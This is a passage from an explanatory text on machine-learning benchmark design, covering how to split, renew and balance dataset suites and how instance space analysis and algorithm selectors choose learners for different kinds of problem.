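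Related datasets have to be on the same side of the split. If one version of a task is in the development set and another is in the final test, the team has already tuned its method on a task very similar to the test task. Eimer and colleagues therefore prefer holding out whole problems, rather than variants of a problem, when researchers work across problems.

Pretrained models need an extra check because they may already have been trained on the test data. *Sustained software development, not number of citations or journal choice, is indicative of accurate bioinformatic software* applied the three neutrality conditions to published comparisons of biology software. It counted the choice of data as rational only if the test data were independent of the data used to train the tools.

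Held-back datasets protect against tuning to the test, but they have the same gaps as the collection they come from. The protection also weakens once the team publishes its results, because other researchers can then tune their learners to the same datasets.

### Renewing a suite

*OpenML Benchmarking Suites* proposes correcting and extending benchmark suites regularly, for example once a year. On OpenML, only a suite's creator can change it, and each suite has its own identifier, so readers can tell which set of tasks a result refers to. Eimer and colleagues advise researchers to use the newest version of a suite, state which version it is, and extend an existing suite where possible instead of starting another.

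Version labels matter even for tiny datasets. Longjohn and colleagues report that several versions of the iris dataset circulated for years with different measurements for the same flowers, so published accuracies on it may not be comparable. Renewing a benchmark suite causes the same problem on a larger scale. A new learner may beat last year's best score only because this year's datasets are easier. To check, the maintainers have to run the old learners on the new datasets, which takes more computation as the number of learners grows.

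Updating a benchmark helps only if researchers adopt the new version. A corrected copy of the German credit data has been available since 2019, but the faulty original remained in wide use. The 2018 OpenML suite was still in use in 2025. Datasets published after a learner was finished provide the strongest test of it, but they are no more representative than older ones unless the maintainers look for kinds of problem that the benchmark lacks.

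### Representative or diverse

Most advice on benchmarks is to use suites that are both representative and diverse, but these aims can conflict. A representative suite contains each kind of problem in proportion to how often users meet it, so an algorithm's average score on the suite estimates its average performance in use. A diverse suite includes a larger share of rare problems to reveal weaknesses.

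Kononova, van Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking that Matters*, trace part of this conflict to the different aims of research and industry. Researchers want to understand why an algorithm does well or badly, while a company wants one that will work on its own problem and often has little time or money for testing. They write about search algorithms, but the distinction also applies to learning algorithms.

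Kononova and colleagues' main example is BBOB, a popular suite of artificial functions. It includes a sphere, which curves equally in every direction, and an ellipsoid, which is an extremely stretched version of the sphere. Comparing an algorithm's results on the two shows whether stretching causes it trouble, regardless of how common such stretching is in practice. But the functions were not chosen to represent real problems, so they consider an average over the suite rather meaningless, even though people use such averages to name the best algorithm.

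The same pair of learners can look very different on the two kinds of suite. Suppose A leads B by 2 points on a common kind of problem, which makes up 95% of the target population, and trails by 20 points on a rare kind, which makes up the rest. A's average lead is

0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 20 = 0.9 points.

A representative suite of 20 datasets has a 36% chance of containing none of the rare kind, in which case it would not reveal A's weakness. A diverse suite with ten datasets of each kind would reveal the weakness clearly, but B would lead by 9 points on the unweighted average.

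Farthest-first selection makes a suite more diverse. In the example with five datasets, the unusual one made up a fifth of the pool but a third of the subset. The COSEAL guidelines also recommend a mix of difficulties, because a suite of only very easy or very hard problems may be uninformative. If a collection has no datasets of a rare kind, researchers can sometimes generate artificial ones.

Researchers can get much of the benefit of both designs by testing enough datasets of each kind and reporting results for each kind separately. Anyone who knows how common each kind is among their own problems can then calculate a weighted average, as pollsters do when they give more weight to underrepresented groups. In the example, weights of 95% and 5% replace B's apparent lead of 9 points with A's true lead of 0.9 points.

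The weights can be approximate. If the rare kind makes up a share r of a user's problems, A's average lead is 2 − 22r points, so A is better on average if r is below 1/11. A user who meets the rare kind about once in 50 problems can choose A without a precise count, unless trailing by 20 points on one of those problems would be unacceptable. Someone with only one problem to solve needs to know which kind it is.

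## Mapping which learner suits which kind of problem

To choose a learner suited to a kind of problem, a user must know which kind of problem they have. Researchers therefore look for properties that users can measure before choosing a learner, and study how these properties relate to which learner performs best.

### Rice's framework

Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*, set out the framework that most of this research still uses. Its first applications were programs for solving differential equations, but it fits learning algorithms equally well. It has four parts:

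- the problems, which here are datasets
- the features, which are measured properties of each problem
- the algorithms to choose from
- the performance of each algorithm on each problem.

A selection mapping is a rule that takes a problem's features and returns an algorithm. In the version that *Algorithm Selection for Search* (2012) reproduces, the choice depends only on the features, so two datasets with the same features get the same recommendation even if different learners perform best on them.

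COSEAL's *Algorithm Selection* defines the task as finding the mapping s that gives the best value of

E[m(i, s(i))],

where i is a problem drawn from a distribution D, s(i) is the algorithm chosen for it, and m is that algorithm's performance. D has the same role as the problem distribution in Wolpert's inner-product formula, so a selector is also good or bad only for a particular mix of problems.

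The gains from choosing an algorithm for each problem can be large. In a 2014 contest for programs that solve logic problems, the best of 35 entries solved 77% of the 300 problems. Someone who picked the right entry for each problem would have solved 92%. In the comparison of 179 classifiers described earlier, the corresponding gap was 4.9 points of accuracy, though part of that was luck.

### Two properties and two learners

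Suppose that two properties determine how learners A and B compare: how much the classes overlap, u, and how large the dataset is, v. Both are on a scale from 0 to 1, and A's lead in percentage points is

4 − 8u − 4v.

If we draw a square map of datasets with overlap along one side and size along the other, A does better in a triangle at the corner where datasets are small and cleanly separated. This triangle covers a quarter of the map, and B does better everywhere else.

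| Dataset | Class overlap | Size | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +2.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | +1.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | +1.6 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −3.6 |
| 6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −4.4 |

In a suite of only the first four datasets, A would win every time, by 1.7 points on average. Fifty datasets from the same corner would give the same result with a very small p-value. But if problems are spread evenly over the map, B wins on three-quarters of them and leads by 2 points on average.

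Whether B is the better general choice still depends on which problems people have. In the corner of the map where overlap is below 0.25 and size is below 0.5, A leads by 2 points on average. If more than about 56% of a user's problems come from this corner, and the rest are spread evenly over the remainder of the map, A is better overall for that user.

Someone who knew the map could use A inside the triangle and B outside it. This would beat always using B by only a third of a point on average, because the triangle is small and most of A's leads inside it are small too.

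### Instance space analysis

Muñoz, Villanova and colleagues (2017) drew a map of this kind for real data in *Instance spaces for machine learning classification*. They call each dataset an instance and the map an instance space. They ran ten classifiers with default settings on 235 datasets, 210 of them from UCI. The classifiers were naive Bayes, linear and quadratic discriminant analysis, two decision trees, nearest neighbours, three support vector machines and a random forest.

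They started with 509 meta-features, ranging from simple counts to the error rates of very quick learners. These included measures of class complexity like those that Macià and Bernadó-Mansilla had applied to UCI. To find which meta-features reflect difficulty, the researchers listed 12 circumstances that can trouble classifiers, such as unbalanced classes or missing values. They then altered six small datasets to make each circumstance better or worse. In one case, they relabelled examples so that a flat boundary separated the classes, and checked which meta-features changed.

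They started with the meta-features that responded most consistently, then added popular ones from earlier research and the complexity measures. They kept ten that correlated with the classifiers' errors but not too strongly with one another. These include class balance, the share of examples near a boundary between classes, and the error rate of a decision tree with a single split.

A different analyst could reasonably have ended up with different features, and so with a map on which different datasets were neighbours. The six altered datasets came from only four sources, because the researchers used the breast cancer and iris data twice, once in full and once with two features. Muñoz and colleagues accept that a larger collection might change the selection of features.

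As a check, the researchers trained a model to predict from the ten meta-features whether each classifier's error on a dataset would exceed 20%. The model was wrong on 7% of datasets for nearest neighbours and 16% for linear discriminant analysis. These error rates are probably somewhat optimistic, because datasets with missing values appear twice in the collection, once with those values filled in, so the model could train on one version and be tested on the other. Predicting that a dataset is hard is also less useful than predicting which learner will do best on it. If all ten classifiers have an error of 40%, correctly predicting that each will exceed 20% gives no reason to prefer any of them.

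The next step was to turn ten numbers per dataset into two. Each map coordinate is a weighted sum of the ten meta-features. The researchers chose the weights so that straight-line formulas could recover the meta-features and the classifiers' error rates from the two coordinates as accurately as possible. In symbols, they minimised

Σ (meta-feature − its estimate)² + Σ (error rate − its estimate)².

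Difficulty tends to rise steadily in one direction across the map. Position on the map accounts for about 80% of the variation in error for nearest neighbours, but only 46% for the random forest and 37% for quadratic discriminant analysis.

Finally, the researchers marked out each classifier's footprint, the region where it can be expected to do well. They joined nearby datasets into triangles, then kept each triangle that contained enough datasets if the classifier did well on at least 75% of them. The table gives the footprints of five classifiers as shares of the occupied map.

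| Classifier | Error of 20% or less | Lowest error of the ten |
|---|---|---|
| J48 decision tree | 63.7% | 6.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 62.4% | 0.6% |
| Linear support vector machine | 53.1% | 5.4% |
| Random forest | 50.4% | 15.9% |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | 8.5% | 0% |

The decision tree is the strongest classifier by the first measure and the random forest by the second. The regions in the last column add up to 34% for all ten classifiers, so the analysis identifies no best classifier on about two-thirds of the map.

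Muñoz and colleagues regard footprint area as an objective measure of a classifier's power, because adding many similar datasets does not enlarge it. But this measure gives every part of the map equal weight, and the choice of meta-features determines how large each part is. Footprint area is therefore another weighted average, and nobody has matched its weights to the problems people have.

### Gaps in UCI

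Most of the classifiers failed in the same parts of the map, and large areas were empty. On one dataset near an edge, only the J48 tree had an error of 20% or less, but a single dataset is too little evidence to say that J48 is strong there. The researchers concluded that UCI and the two smaller collections they used are not diverse enough to show the classifiers' strengths and weaknesses.

They also considered two other explanations. The classifiers may really be much alike at their default settings, or the meta-features may miss what distinguishes them. When the researchers added 247 OpenML datasets to the map, many landed in areas already occupied, but some filled an empty corner. MATILDA's *Learning and Model Fitting*, a page on the Melbourne team's website, describes existing benchmarks, including OpenML, as less diverse than desired. The team has made similar maps for regression, forecasting,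 clustering and anomaly detection.

An empty area does not always need filling, because some combinations of meta-features may be impossible and others may never occur in data that people collect. Muñoz and colleagues did not know exactly which combinations are possible.

### Generating datasets for the empty areas

Muñoz and colleagues proposed filling the gaps with artificial data. Their program starts with random clouds of points, assigns each cloud to a class, and shifts and reshapes the clouds until the dataset's meta-features match a target. In one test, they kept the datasets the same size as the iris dataset (150 examples, four features and three classes) and chose targets all over the map. The program produced datasets far from iris on the map, but it did not reach every target in the time allowed.

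Data made this way may not resemble any real data. Every feature is a number, so there are no categories such as job titles, and every cloud is bell-shaped. This could favour some learners. For example, quadratic discriminant analysis assumes that each class forms one bell-shaped cloud, so it might do better on such data than on real tables. The researchers say they still have to check whether generated datasets are useful as well as different.

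Another of their tests shows that two datasets can be at almost the same point on a two-dimensional map and still suit different classifiers. They generated datasets meant to imitate iris and ran all ten classifiers on them. The errors differed from those on iris by about 3 percentage points on average, which the researchers took as a sign that the method works. But linear discriminant analysis, which had the lowest error of the ten on iris (1.3%), had the highest (10.8%) on a generated dataset at almost the same point on the map.

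The two-dimensional projection is only part of the problem. The researchers also generated ten datasets that approximately matched iris on all ten meta-features, and linear discriminant analysis had an average error of 6.7% on those. Unless small mismatches have large effects, the meta-features must leave out something that affects this classifier's error.

### Choosing a suite from the map

Researchers have since used the same map to choose small benchmark suites from the 235 datasets. The user decides how many datasets to include, and a program searches for the way to place that many equal circles on the map, each centred on a dataset, that covers the most area. These suites are meant to be varied, whereas the suites described earlier are meant to keep the full ranking. For a hard suite, the program searches only the quarter of the map where datasets are most difficult.

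The method tends to select isolated datasets. For example, *teaching* appeared in the suites of 3, 4, 5, 20 and 30 datasets because it has few neighbours. The 30-dataset suite generally had a wider spread of error rates than a random selection, and about the same spread as the whole collection.

The linear support vector machine had the best average rank on the diverse suite of 30, and the random forest had the best on the hard suite of 30. Quadratic discriminant analysis came last on both. Statistical tests did not clearly separate the two winners on either suite, so the two may be nearly tied. Still, the choice of suite would have determined the winner in a paper that used only one.

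### When a recommendation beats the best single algorithm

A selector is worth using only if it does better than always using the algorithm with the best average. Let m(a, x) be the expected score of algorithm a on problems with features x. The most that any selector can gain from these features is

E[max m(a, x)] − max E[m(a, x)].

The first term is the average score when the best algorithm is chosen separately for each x. The second is the highest average score that any single algorithm achieves over all problems. The difference is never negative, and it is zero if one algorithm is best for every x that occurs. In the example with learners A and B, it is a third of a point.

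A selector can therefore help only if different algorithms perform best on different problems and the features help predict which. Liu and Guyon consider an ideal case in which the distribution of tasks is perfectly known. They derive conditions under which each of four strategies is optimal, from choosing at random to making the best possible recommendation. They also measure the complexity of a recommendation problem by the size of the smallest group of algorithms that complement one another.

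Real selectors are trained on limited data and sometimes choose the wrong algorithm, and the resulting losses can exceed the possible gain. Collins (2019), in *Meta-Learned Per-Instance Algorithm Selection in Scholarly Recommender Systems*, built a selector for a service that recommends research papers. For each request, it chose among several algorithms that look for similar articles. On stored data, its score was 88% higher than the average algorithm's but only 3% higher than the best one's.

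Even the 3% did not carry over to live users. They clicked on 0.51% of the selector's recommendations, compared with 0.44% when the service picked algorithms at random and 0.58% when it always used the best one. The selector compares well with an average or random choice, but the service would have got a higher click rate by always using the best algorithm.

### From test suites to robots and drones

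In *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models*, Cenikj, Tuba and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that choose search algorithms still work on new kinds of problem. Two of their four problem sets, BBOB and CEC, were academic suites of artificial functions. The other two came from the practical tasks of planning a robot's movements and drones' flight paths around obstacles.

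The researchers ran eight search algorithms on every problem, in versions with 6 to 30 variables. They described each problem by 62 features and trained a random forest to predict how well each algorithm would do. The selector then chose the algorithm predicted to do best. They compared it with a baseline that always used the algorithm with the best average on the training problems. They scored both from 0, for always choosing the worst algorithm, to 1, for always choosing the best.

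Selectors trained on one set of problems and tested on another beat the baseline only sporadically. With 24 or 30 variables, selectors trained on the robot problems beat the baseline by about 0.1 to 0.2. With six variables there was almost no transfer, except that a selector trained on CEC beat the baseline on the drone problems by as much as 0.8.

That figure reflects a very poor baseline as well as a good selector. No score can exceed 1, so the baseline must have scored 0.2 or less, which means the best algorithm on CEC was close to the worst on those drone problems. Switching to another fixed algorithm might have brought much of the same gain. The gain also shrank to between 0.1 and 0.4 when the researchers rescaled the problems before measuring their features.

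Many selectors had learned to choose one algorithm almost every time. On problems with six variables, those trained on BBOB chose the same algorithm 90% of the time, and those trained on the drone problems did so 96% of the time, so they could hardly beat a baseline that made nearly the same choice. A researcher with only the first four datasets in the two-learner example would be in a similar position, having never seen A lose.

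The features also showed how different the practical problems were. Cenikj and colleagues pooled the problems from two sets, paired similar ones, and counted the pairs with one problem from each set. With 30 variables, the count for BBOB and CEC reached 69% of the maximum. For most comparisons involving robots or drones, it was close to zero.

When the researchers trained selectors on a mixture of all four sets, every selector beat the baseline. This is a good reason to include practical problems in the training data. But the test problems came from the same four sets, so the result doesn't show whether the selectors would beat the baseline on a fifth kind of problem.

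### The selector's own inductive bias

A selector is itself a learner, trained on past problems and the learners that did best on them, so the no-free-lunch theorems apply to it as they did to the contests between the two professors.

Suppose two selectors learn from the first four datasets in the example, using the same features. One copies the winner from the most similar known dataset. For dataset 6, that is dataset 4, so it recommends A. The other fits a linear formula to the four leads, recovers 4 − 8u − 4v exactly, and correctly recommends B. The second selector is right only because the true relation happens to be linear, and the four datasets don't guarantee that it stays linear outside the region they cover.

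In a survey of methods that learn from earlier tasks, Vanschoren notes that experience from those tasks does not help with an unrelated new one, but sees plenty of opportunities to use it in real-world tasks. *Algorithm Selection for Search* suggests that a mapping that generalises well may be preferable to the one that performs best. To find out whether a mapping generalises, researchers have to test it on kinds of problem left out of its training, as Cenikj and colleagues did.

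Van Stein, Kononova and Bäck (2025), in *From Performance to Understanding*, argue that researchers should design algorithms for well-defined classes of problem instead of looking for one that is best overall. They see instance space analysis as an early step towards explaining benchmark results, but think current methods still cannot make reliable predictions for unseen problems.

A map can still help someone with a new dataset draw up a shortlist of learners. If the dataset falls among many known ones and the same few learners do well on most of them, those learners are sensible candidates to test on held-back data. If it falls in an empty area, the map gives little reason to prefer any learner.
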